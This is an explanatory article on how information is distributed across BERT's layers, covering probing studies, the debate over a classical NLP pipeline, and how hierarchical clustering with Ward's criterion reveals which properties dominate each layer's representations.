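# Lexical and class-aligned information across the layers of BERT, and what clustering reveals about each layer

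## BERT's layers and the two kinds of information

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers, then recomputes that vector over a series of layers so that it also reflects the surrounding words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described two sizes of the model in *BERT*. The smaller, BERT-base, has twelve layers, 768 numbers per vector and about 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

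Researchers commonly say that BERT's early layers hold lexical information (about the word itself) and syntactic information (about its grammar), while its late layers hold information about the classes of whatever task the model performs. This is roughly right, but it doesn't distinguish between two versions of the model or between two senses of "hold".

Unlike BERT, the best-known language models of 2026 generate text, and they are far larger. But models of BERT's type, called encoders, are still used to classify and find documents. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) attributes this to their low running cost and high quality per parameter, and *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) favours them as the default wherever the set of labels is fixed. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares matched pairs of encoders and text-generating models, and finds that the encoders' kind of training gives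 better classification and retrieval, while the other kind gives better generation. Researchers also still build new encoders, such as the one in *UltraBERT* (2026), which has 150 million parameters and equals a model 2.3 times its size on classification. Others study encoders' layers. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026), Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues followed eight word classes through the layers of two newer encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird, and two text generators.

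### From text to vectors

BERT's vocabulary has only 30,000 entries, so a program called the tokeniser cuts rarer words into pieces, called subwords, that the vocabulary does contain. "Flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. A token is any item in the resulting sequence, whether a whole word, a subword or a special symbol. Every input starts with the special symbol [CLS], which corresponds to no word and whose use is explained with fine-tuning. To get a single vector for a word like "flightless", researchers have to combine the vectors of its pieces, usually by averaging them, as Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) do in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*.

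Layer 0, the embedding layer, comes before BERT's twelve transformer layers. For each token it adds three vectors of 768 numbers: one for the vocabulary entry, one for the token's position in the sequence, and one that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second sentence when the input is a pair. The sum does not depend on the neighbouring words. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, illustrate this with "current", which can mean a flow of electricity, a type of bank account or a movement of the sea. At layer 0 all three have the same vector apart from position. If a later layer separates the three senses, the difference must come from context.

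Layers 1 to 12 add context. (Some papers also count layer 0 and give BERT-base thirteen layers.) Each of layers 1 to 12 performs two steps, which BERT takes from the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation.

The first step is attention. The layer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum of all the values. If the queries, keys and values are stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula for the whole sequence is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Each layer of BERT-base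 does this twelve times in parallel, with different matrices and 64-number vectors, and merges the results. BERT is called "bidirectional" because the weights cover the words on both sides of a token, whereas many text-generating models allow attention only to what comes before.

In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them back to 768, using the same learned weights at every position.

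Each step adds to the vector it starts from instead of replacing it. If x is the incoming vector, the output is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where Sublayer stands for attention or the feed-forward network and LayerNorm rescales the sum. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) confirms that BERT follows this order. The addition of x is called the residual connection, and it gives whatever layer 0 contained about the word a direct path to layer 12, through 24 such additions. But what the layers add can outweigh or cancel what was there before, so one has to measure how much of the original word remains at layer 12.

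### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT's parameters start out random and get their values from two rounds of training. The first, pre-training, needs only text. Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict the original token at each of those positions from its last-layer vector. A mask symbol replaces 80% of the selected tokens, a random word replaces 10% ("my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is apple"), and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. Because any visible word may be wrong or may be one the model must predict, the training favours a useful contextual representation (the vector a layer computes for one occurrence of a word in one sentence) for every token. It also favours last-layer vectors that carry information about which word belongs in each position, which is a reason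 to be cautious about the idea that late layers lose information about the word.

In a second pre-training task, BERT received two stretches of text and predicted, from the last-layer vector of [CLS], whether the second followed the first in the original document. It reached 97% to 98% accuracy, but Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training.

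Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on labelled examples of one task, such as film-review sentences that people have marked as positive or negative. It adds only an output layer, which for sentence classification is a matrix with one row of 768 weights per class, or 1,536 weights for two classes. Multiplying the last-layer vector of [CLS] by this matrix gives a score for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the parameters, old and new, to make the correct label more probable. On the sentiment task, which has about 67,000 training examples, BERT-base reached 93.5% accuracy on the test set.

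In sentence classification, the output layer takes in only [CLS], so the layer 12 vectors of the ordinary words don't affect the prediction, although their layer 11 vectors do, through attention. Training therefore doesn't directly push the ordinary words at layer 12 to follow the task's classes. If they come to do so too, the likely explanation is that layer 11 already carries the classes and layer 12 applies the same weights at every position. In a task that labels each word, such as part-of-speech tagging, the output layer instead takes in every token's last vector.

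Devlin and colleagues also left the pre-trained parameters unchanged and passed the vectors of chosen layers to a separate classifier. They tested this on named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text, and measured the F1 score, which runs to 100 and accounts for both missed names and false alarms. Layer 0 scored 91.0, and layer 11 scored 95.6, compared with 94.9 for layer 12, the final layer. Concatenating the vectors of the last four layers gave 96.1, close to the 96.4 of full fine-tuning. The score for layer 0 somewhat overstates the information in that layer alone, because the classifier was itself a network that combined information across the sentence.

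### Four kinds of information about one word

Take the word "flat" in the sentence "The jokes fall flat after the first hour."

Lexical information concerns the word itself, regardless of the sentence it appears in. For "flat", this includes its four letters, its opening "fl", the stem it shares with "flatter" and "flatten", and dictionary meanings such as "level". Syntactic information concerns the word's grammatical role, here that of an adjective completing the verb "fall". Semantic information, in the contextual sense, is what the word means in this sentence. Here "flat" means that the jokes fail to amuse, so it belongs with "dull" and "lame" rather than with "horizontal". Class-aligned information ties the word to a task's label. If the sentence comes from a review labeled "negative", this occurrence of "flat" counts as negative and, strictly speaking, so does this occurrence of "hour".

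The two kinds of information can overlap. Dalvi and colleagues found a group of words in BERT that are all superlative adjectives ending in "-est", so they share both spelling and grammar. They also use "lexical" more narrowly, for surface features such as capital letters, shared letter sequences and affixes. They classify groups like the names of ice-hockey teams as "semantic", although one could sort many of those names using a reference book, without seeing them in a sentence. Calling a layer "lexical" can therefore mean slightly different things in different papers.

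Class-aligned information, unlike the other three, exists only relative to a chosen task. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, define it for clusters, which are groups of contextual representations that lie close together in one layer. A cluster is positive if at least 95% of its members come from sentences labelled positive, negative if at least 95% come from sentences labelled negative, and neutral otherwise. They found only neutral clusters at every layer of the pre-trained model.

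Whether a property is a class or ordinary syntactic information can depend on the training alone. Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT on part-of-speech tagging and another on sentiment. In the final layers, more than 80% of the tagging model's clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, compared with fewer than 5% of the sentiment model's. "Adjective" is a class only for the tagging model, so the claim that the last layers lose syntax fits the sentiment model but is badly wrong for the tagging model. Fine-tuning does not always align clusters with labels. The researchers found no such alignment in a model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps because that label describes a relation between two sentences and individual words give little hint of it. A claim about BERT's late layers therefore has to specify whether the model was fine-tuned, and on what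 task.

### Present or dominant

The common summary combines findings about different models. Dalvi and colleagues' study of the pre-trained model supports the first half, since they found mostly shallow lexical groups in the lower layers. But they found semantic groups in the higher layers, and this finding did not involve task classes. The second half of the summary comes from fine-tuned models.

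Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, give an example that shows why the summary is attractive. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on sentiment and, for a negative review, looked up the cluster around the token that contributed most to the prediction. At layer 0 the cluster held comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. At layer 6 it held adjectives and adverbs of negative sentiment, and at layer 12 it held the [CLS] vectors of similar sentences. However, this is a single example, and part of the apparent movement from vocabulary to class comes from a change in the token, from a word at layer 0 to a symbol that stands for the sentence at layer 12.

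Even for a fixed model and token, "layer 12 contains class information" can mean two things. The information may be present, so that some method could recover it from the vectors, or it may dominate, so that the distances between vectors depend mainly on class. Marques and colleagues draw much the same distinction between what a trained classifier can decode from a layer and what the layer's own geometry keeps apart. Researchers can test for presence by training probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the vectors, and for dominance by clustering the vectors.

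A made-up example shows how clustering can miss information that a classifier can use. Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 768. The first is +10 for adjectives and −10 for nouns, and the second is +1 for words from positive reviews and −1 for words from negative ones. Two adjectives from opposite reviews then have a squared distance of 2² = 4, while an adjective and a noun from the same review have a squared distance of 20² = 400. A method that forms two groups by distance will separate adjectives from nouns, whichever reviews they come from, yet a classifier that uses only the second number will get every review right. If fine-tuning then stretches the second number to ±30, words from opposite reviews have a squared distance of at least 60² = 3,600, and the groups follow the reviews even though the first number hasn't changed.

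This layer has neither lost its grammatical information nor gained sentiment information, although the clusters alone would suggest both. Fine-tuning can also shrink the first number until no classifier can use it. The grammatical information is then lost, but the clusters would look the same.

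## What trained probes find in each layer

To test whether layer 5 of BERT contains each word's part of speech, a researcher runs sentences with known parts of speech through the model, saves the layer 5 vector of every word, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the vectors. BERT's own parameters stay fixed. The simplest probe is a matrix W and a list of offsets b, which training adjusts until softmax(Wh + b) gives a high probability to the right label for a word with vector h. With 45 parts of speech and 768 numbers per vector, W has 34,560 weights. The researcher then scores the probe on new sentences and repeats the procedure at the other layers.

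A high probe score shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a small classifier can extract. Showing that BERT uses the information requires experiments that remove it. A low score is weaker evidence, because the layer may contain the information in a form that the probe can't extract. Scores also mean little without a baseline. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, presumably because most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

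### An order of tasks

Tenney, Das and Pavlick tested whether BERT repeats the steps of older language software, which ran as a pipeline of programs. One program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to the things they refer to. The researchers turned these steps into probing tasks and added two more about meaning, for a total of eight.

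The tasks share a format called edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). The probe receives the vectors of one or two stretches of text and must label the stretch, or the relation between the two. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", it might receive the vectors of "smoked" and "toronto" and have to label Toronto as the side that lost. It doesn't receive the other words, so it can use information about them only if those two vectors already contain it.

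The 2019 pipeline study measures the depth of a task in two ways. One is the centre of gravity, for which a single probe has access to all the layers at once. For BERT-base, it receives a weighted mixture of a token's thirteen vectors:

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₁₂h₁₂)

The weights s₀ to s₁₂ come out of a softmax, and γ scales the whole sum. Training sets them together with the probe, separately for each task, and a large weight suggests that the layer is useful for that task. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

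0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + 12·s₁₂

This number is 6 both when all thirteen layers have equal weight and when a task's information is entirely in layer 6. The researchers therefore also report how far each task's weights are from equal.

The other measure, the expected layer, uses a series of probes. Probe 0 has access to layer 0 only, probe 1 to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to probe 12. The gain from adding layer k is Δₖ = score(probe k) − score(probe k−1), and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

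(1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 12·Δ₁₂) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₂)

In an invented example with three layers above layer 0, the scores are 80 at layer 0 and 86, 89 and 90 at layers 1 to 3. The gains are 6, 3 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. This calculation leaves out the 80 points from layer 0. So for parts of speech, the expected layer describes at most the 11% of words that layer 0 gets wrong.

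By both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues report mainly on BERT-large, the 24-layer version, but they found generally the same order in BERT-base, with each task at about the same relative depth.

The order in which these kinds of information appear is clearer than their locations. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, whereas information about meaning was spread over nearly the whole network. For two of the semantic tasks, the mixing weights were close to equal, so their centre of gravity doesn't identify a particular layer that holds the information. The two measures also point to different depths. In BERT-large, the largest gains in probe performance mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the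 mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which let a probe guess the labels of many easy examples long before the layer where the information is in its most useful form.

Individual sentences often depart from the pipeline order. In the Toronto example, according to a conference poster by Tenney and colleagues, probes on BERT-base show that the role of "toronto" as the thing smoked is settled by layer 2 or 3, while its label changes from place to organisation (a sports team) over layers 3 to 7. Role labelling, supposedly a later step than entity labelling, thus comes first and may help with it. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a television network, the label of "today" changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5.

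### Syntax in the middle layers

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed each layer of BERT-base separately on ten sentence-level tasks, giving the probes only the [CLS] vector. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the tasks in the paper's three groups.

| What the probe must predict | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
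| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| A swap of two neighbouring words | Syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
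| Singular or plural subject | Semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Singular or plural object | Semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| A random replacement of a noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| A swap of two coordinated clauses | Semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Probes for the syntactic tasks do best at layers 6, 7 and 9, so the common summary, which places syntax in the early layers with vocabulary, puts it several layers too low. Pre-trained BERT also retains syntactic information in later layers. Probes identify top-level phrases better at layer 12 than at any of layers 1 to 4, and they detect a swap of two words almost as easily at layer 12 as at layer 9.

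Even this decline may have little to do with what BERT learned. Jawahar and colleagues ran the same probes on an untrained BERT with random parameters. Between layers 7 and 11, accuracy on top-level phrases falls by 3.8 points in the trained model and 3.4 points in the untrained one. The trained model stays 39 to 40 points more accurate across these layers.

The conclusion that semantic information is at the top is less secure. Three of the five semantic tasks concern tense and grammatical number, and probe accuracy on these peaks at layers 6, 7 and 9, as it does on the syntactic tasks. Accuracy on the tense task barely changes from layer 5 onwards. Only the task of detecting a randomly replaced word has its best accuracy at layer 12, and that task closely resembles the part of BERT's pre-training in which some words are replaced with random ones.

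At layer 1, the word-content probe identifies the word in only 24.9% of sentences. Layer 1 does contain lexical information, but [CLS] has to collect it from the other words through attention, and the score measures how much it has collected so far. The score falls after layer 4, to 42.8% at layer 11, then rises to 49.1% at layer 12. An untrained BERT scores about 0.1% at layer 12, so the last layer of the pre-trained model still contains a good deal of information about which words were in the sentence.

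The middle layers also did best on a test that didn't use [CLS], which suggests that their peak in the table isn't only an effect of [CLS] collecting information slowly. Jawahar and colleagues gave probes the vector of a masked verb and had them predict whether the verb was singular or plural. This is harder in a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular but the verb is plural. When no misleading noun intervened, layer 1 scored 90.9 and layer 8 was best with 95.7. With one such noun, layer 1 scored 40.4, worse than guessing, while layer 8 scored 75.7. With three or four, layer 9 was best but scored only around 50. Early layers therefore seem to contain enough syntax when the neighbouring words settle the verb's number, but harder cases need the middle layers.

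The same researchers also looked for tree structure by training a network to imitate BERT's sentence vector. The network combined the words' layer 0 vectors with a code for each word's position, such as its place counted from the left or right, or its place in the sentence's syntax tree. A closer imitation suggests that BERT combines words in roughly that way. In layers 1 to 4, left-to-right or right-to-left order worked as well as the syntax tree or better. The syntax tree gave the lowest error in every layer from 5 to 12. It also beat random trees, so its advantage can't come just from having branches.

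One clustering result does favour the early layers. When Jawahar and colleagues clustered the vectors of short phrases such as "to demonstrate", the clusters matched the phrase types best at layer 1, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.19 at layer 12. Clustering shows which information dominates the vectors, so the lower score does not mean that layer 12 lacks information about phrase type. The phrases were also only a few words long, so little context is needed to identify their type. This result, together with the early appearance of part-of-speech information, probably explains why the summary puts syntax so low. Grammar that comes with a word or its neighbours is available early, while the structure of the whole sentence is clearest in the middle layers.

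### Word meaning and the top layers

Probe scores for the meaning of individual words keep rising through more layers. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, using 34 broad classes of meaning, such as "food" and "organization". "Apple" belongs to "organization" in "Apple stock rises" and to "food" in "Apple juice is healthy". They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each class on words in Wikipedia sentences, with at most 100 sentences for each pairing of a word with a class. The test covered 77,706 such pairings, and a pairing counted as correct if the probe was right about at least half of its sentences.

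Zhao and colleagues number the transformer layers from 0 to 11, but the layer numbers here follow the more common 1 to 12. The F1 score rose with every layer and reached almost 85 out of 100. The biggest gains came early, including about 4 points between layers 1 and 2, and layers 11 and 12 added very little. The researchers suggest that these last two layers serve mainly to predict masked words.

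The improvement comes from context. When BERT received a word with no sentence around it, all layers did about equally badly. Two to four words on either side gave most of the improvement, and more than about five added only a little. For example, in "The Azande speak Zande", the probe needs "speak" to tell that "Zande" is a language here and not a people.

Another of their results suggests that lexical information is not confined to the early layers. They averaged BERT's vectors for a word across all its sentences. The resulting vector can't distinguish the word's uses, so it works like a dictionary entry. Averages from layer 11 predicted a word's possible classes better than BERT's input vectors did, and better than GloVe and fastText, two older systems that give each word one fixed vector. Although layer 0 identifies the word, layer 11 apparently contains more of its dictionary meaning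 in a form that a probe can use.

If the top layers specialise in predicting masked words, they should be less useful for other purposes. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) compares the layers of several models over a range of tasks. In recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, the higher layers were more specialised for the pre-training task. Transformers showed no such pattern, according to Jawahar and colleagues' summary of the study. The best layer of a transformer varied with the task and was usually near the middle. This is consistent with Devlin and colleagues' finding that layer 11 was slightly better than layer 12 for recognising names, and it is a practical reason not to use the last layer of pre-trained BERT by default.

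### When the probe learns the task

All these scores depend on a classifier trained on labelled examples. A probe with enough weights could learn from the examples alone that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb, as long as it could identify each word from its vector. Its high score would then reflect the probe's training rather than any grammar in BERT. This is a real concern for large probes such as those of Zhao and colleagues, which have an intermediate layer of 1,024 units and nearly 790,000 weights for each yes-or-no decision.

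Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. In a control task, each word of the vocabulary receives a label at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always have label 12, and "eat" label 3. Since the labels are arbitrary, BERT can't have learned them in pre-training, and a probe can only score well by memorising which word has which label. The researchers then define

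selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 65% on the control task, while a larger probe scores 96% and 90%. The linear probe's selectivity is 30 points and the larger probe's is 6. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what the vectors encode, because it could have learned nearly any labelling of the same words.

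Using the same kind of probe on every layer is not quite enough to establish how the layers differ, because the choice of measure can change which layer ranks best. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, a model from before BERT with two recurrent layers above its word vectors, the first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy, but the second gave substantially higher selectivity. This matters for BERT too, because a control task is easy wherever a probe can tell which word a vector belongs to, so selectivity tends to be lower in the layers where lexical information is most accessible.

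The BERT studies include other partial checks on their probes. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs on words that didn't occur in the training set, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising a list of words. They also replaced BERT's vectors with random ones, averaged over the words of each sentence. BERT did clearly better, but the random vectors still performed strongly, which shows that a probe can do a lot with only the identities of the surrounding words. Jawahar and colleagues ran a similar check with an untrained model, which at layer 12 predicted sentence length with 90.9% accuracy, 21.4 points higher than trained BERT.

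The finding that syntax peaks in the middle layers still holds. A probe cannot easily pass the agreement test by memorising words, because the verb it must judge is hidden and the probe has to find the right noun despite a misleading one between that noun and the verb. The evidence on parts of speech is weaker, because the word alone determines most of the labels.

### The dispute over the pipeline

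The order of tasks across BERT's layers may depend on the test examples, even if the probes measure what BERT contains. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, point out that tasks differ in how much text they involve. They define an example's context length as the distance from the first to the last token in the spans that the probe must label. A name usually covers a few tokens, but a pronoun can be far from what it refers to. Perhaps coreference comes late in BERT because its examples are long, not because it depends on meaning.

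A replication on BERT-base, using seven of the eight tasks and leaving out parts of speech, confirmed the original expected-layer results. But for several tasks, including coreference and semantic roles, the expected layer rose when longer examples were included. Among examples of similar length, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than names, and this held at every length. The order reversed when long examples of grammatical links were compared with short examples of names.

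A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose links have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 5 for long ones, while names have 4 and 6, so links come one layer earlier at either length. If 90% of the links are long and 90% of the names are short, the averages are 0.1×3 + 0.9×5 = 4.8 for links and 0.9×4 + 0.1×6 = 4.2 for names, which makes links appear to come later.

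Giving both tasks the same mix of lengths corrects this. The difference between the two tasks' expected layers is calculated at each length, and these differences are averaged, weighted by the proportions of lengths in one of the tasks. In the example, this gives the correct difference of one layer. On the real data, the correction made one difference between tasks more than 50 times larger, shrank another by 86%, and reversed the order of some pairs of tasks.

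By varying the mix of lengths for each task independently, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. The order still isn't arbitrary, since about 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings never arise, and some of the 196 require mixes of lengths that no ordinary dataset would have. But the ranking from any one dataset is poor evidence that BERT processes grammar before meaning, because it depends partly on the length of the examples. The agreement results of Jawahar and colleagues show a similar effect within a single task, with the best layer moving from 8 to 9 as the distance between subject and verb and the number of misleading nouns increase.

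In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the probes of both the pipeline study and Jawahar and colleagues. They concluded that the evidence does not conclusively support a separation of surface, syntactic and semantic knowledge into bottom, middle and upper layers. Their own probe, GridLoc, considers token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers, and they found stronger regularities in these than in depth alone. They object to explaining BERT's structure by layer number, but don't deny that it has a linguistic basis.

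Some of the dispute is about how much "pipeline" should imply. The Toronto example counts against the strong reading, that each step must finish before the next begins, a point acknowledged in the pipeline study. The evidence is considerably better for the weaker claim that, on average, structure across a sentence becomes available later than the properties of single words. That claim is enough to favour layers 6 to 9 when choosing a layer of BERT for syntax, but it doesn't support a finer ranking of tasks within the network.

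### Newer models

By 2025, López-Otal and colleagues had published a systematic review of what the layers of transformers encode. According to Marques and colleagues, it covers some 160 papers, including work on word meaning and on words with several senses. Much of the newest work concerns text generators instead of encoders, and the type of model seems to matter. Marques and colleagues cite a 2024 study by a different Liu and colleagues, which found that information about word meaning peaks around layers 6 to 8 of the 32 layers in Llama-2, a text generator. In encoders like BERT, by contrast, later layers are usually more informative about meaning, which agrees with the rising scores that Zhao and colleagues reported. Marques and colleagues also cite Skean and colleagues (2025), who compared several types of model and found that the training objective determines whether the best representations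 are in the middle layers or spread more evenly across the layers.

The older studies train a separate probe for each layer, so they can show that a score falls but not whether the information has changed form. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) instead trained a probe on some layers and tested it on others. If the probe fails on the other layers, the form must differ between the two sets of layers.

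The researchers used three text-generating models adapted to Greek, each with about 8 billion parameters and layers numbered 0 to 31. In a Greek relative clause, the subject can come before or after the verb without changing the meaning, because case endings show which noun is the subject. The researchers built 128 sentences from templates, half with the usual ("canonical") order and half with the verb first. They reduced each layer's vectors for the tokens after the start of the clause to four statistics (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), then trained a linear probe to predict the word order from them.

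Probes trained and tested on the same layer did best in the middle of the network and fell towards chance at the end. Probes transferred well among roughly layers 5 to 19. But a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on early layers, where it classified 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as canonical. Around layer 22 the probes' weights changed sign, so the same statistics now predicted the opposite word order. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode the information towards the canonical order rather than simply losing it.

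The figure of 99.3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same probe also classified 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical. It gave almost every sentence the same label, which could happen if the four statistics merely shift between layers. The change of sign and the probe's tendency to rank the two kinds of sentence in reverse are stronger evidence, and they point to a change of form. Loss and recoding can also occur together, and the falling scores of the freshly trained probes suggest that some information becomes harder to extract. The researchers note that they tested one construction in one language, that they can't separate canonical order from subject-verb-object order, and that only interventions on the late layers could establish the cause.

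BERT-base has far fewer layers and a different training objective, so its representation of syntax may not change in the same way. But the method would suit it well. For instance, accuracy on top-level phrases falls after layer 7, but this doesn't show whether layer 12 represents those phrases as layer 7 does or in a new form. Testing a layer 7 probe on layer 12 would help to settle this.

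## How a layer's representations are clustered and labelled

A clustering algorithm groups a layer's vectors using only how close together they lie, and the researcher then works out what the words in each group have in common. The researcher doesn't have to choose a property in advance, as a probe requires. Clustering also trains no classifier on labelled examples, so there is no risk that a probe has learned the task by itself. But the result depends on which words are sampled, how many clusters the researcher asks for, and what counts as a match between a cluster and a label.

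### From sentences to vectors

Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences at random from a collection of 2018 news text. These contained about 5 million word occurrences, far too many to cluster, so they reduced the sample to about 210,000. They dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class words, which belong to small fixed sets such as articles, prepositions and pronouns.

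Dalvi and colleagues then ran the sentences through BERT-base and saved each remaining word's vector at layer 0 and at each of the twelve layers above it. Where BERT had split a word into subwords, they averaged the subword vectors. As a result, words that share a subword start out with partly the same numbers, whatever the words mean. The researchers think this is why groups of words with shared letter sequences are so common in the lowest layers.

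The limit of ten occurrences per word stops frequent words from filling whole clusters. With 210,000 vectors in 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 210 members, and no word can account for more than ten of them. But the limit also excludes the most common words from the sample.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, applied the procedure to seven models under the name ConceptX, but chose words by nearly the opposite rule. They dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word, which left 25,000 words in ten contexts each. When they repeated the analysis with words that occurred two to ten times, the trends across layers stayed largely the same. The slight differences were in groups that match dictionary categories, and they attributed these to the many proper nouns among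 rarer words.

The algorithm clusters each layer separately, so cluster 17 of layer 3 has no connection with cluster 17 of layer 4. Researchers usually compare layers by counting how many clusters in each one receive a given kind of label.

### Ward's merge cost

The method that both groups used is agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Every vector begins as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters until K remain, where K is a number that the researcher sets. At each step it picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the means of their clusters. This rule is Ward's criterion. For two clusters A and B with |A| and |B| members, the merger adds

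|A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × d²

where d is the distance between the two means.

The formula follows from the position of the new mean. If n = |A| + |B|, the merged cluster's mean lies on the line between the old means, d|B|/n from A's and d|A|/n from B's. When a cluster's squared distances are measured from a point r away from its mean instead of from the mean itself, their sum increases by r² for each member. The total increase is therefore |A|(d|B|/n)² + |B|(d|A|/n)², which simplifies to |A||B|d²/n.

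The factor in front of d² is 1/2 for two single vectors and 50 for two clusters of 100, so at equal distances the algorithm merges small clusters before large ones. It makes 209,000 merges to get from 210,000 vectors to 1,000 clusters, and it never undoes one.

The same words can form different clusters in different layers, as an invented example with four vectors and K = 2 shows. Two vectors represent "best" and "film" in a positive review, and the other two represent "worst" and "film" in a negative one. Each vector has two numbers. One reflects the word's form and separates "best" and "worst" from "film", and the other reflects the review's class.

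In an early layer, the vectors are (4, 1) for "best", (4, −1) for "worst", (0, 1) for the positive "film" and (0, −1) for the negative "film". In a late layer, they are (1, 4), (1, −4), (0, 4) and (0, −4). The possible first mergers have these costs:

| Merger | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| "best" with "worst" | 2 | 32 |
| the two occurrences of "film" | 2 | 32 |
| "best" with the positive "film" | 8 | 0.5 |
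| "worst" with the negative "film" | 8 | 0.5 |
| "best" with the negative "film" | 10 | 32.5 |
| "worst" with the positive "film" | 10 | 32.5 |

In the early layer, the algorithm first merges "best" with "worst", at a penalty of 2. Adding an occurrence of "film" to that pair would carry a penalty of about 11.3, so the algorithm instead merges the two occurrences of "film", again at a penalty of 2. The two remaining clusters follow word form. In the late layer, the two mergers with the lowest penalties are at 0.5 each, and the clusters follow class.

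A probe could still recover both properties from both layers, as in the earlier example of adjectives and nouns. The clusters show only which property most affects the distances between representations.

The overall size of the vectors doesn't affect the clustering. Multiplying every number in a layer by ten multiplies every possible merger's score by 100, so the same merger still has the lowest score. Stretching one direction more than the others changes the clusters. The late layer in the example differs from the early one in just this way.

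### How many clusters to ask for

The number of clusters, K, also affects the result. Suppose each of the four points in the example stands for 100 words close to it. With K = 2, the early layer still groups words by form and the late layer groups them by class. With K = 4, both layers give the same four clusters, each with one word form and one class. A count of class-aligned clusters would then show no difference between the layers, although the order in which the clusters merge would still differ.

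The effect is less pronounced in real layers, because they vary in hundreds of directions, but it still limits what a count can show. If clusters follow class at K = 1,000, class is one of the properties that separate words at that level of detail, but not necessarily the one that separates them most.

Two standard methods for choosing K failed here. The elbow method plots the total squared distance within clusters against K. The chosen K is at a bend in the curve, beyond which adding clusters reduces the total only slightly. Sajjad and colleagues found no bend, as the total kept falling as K rose, until many clusters had fewer than five words. The silhouette method compares each vector's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its best score was at K = 10, which would put about 25,000 vectors in each cluster on average.

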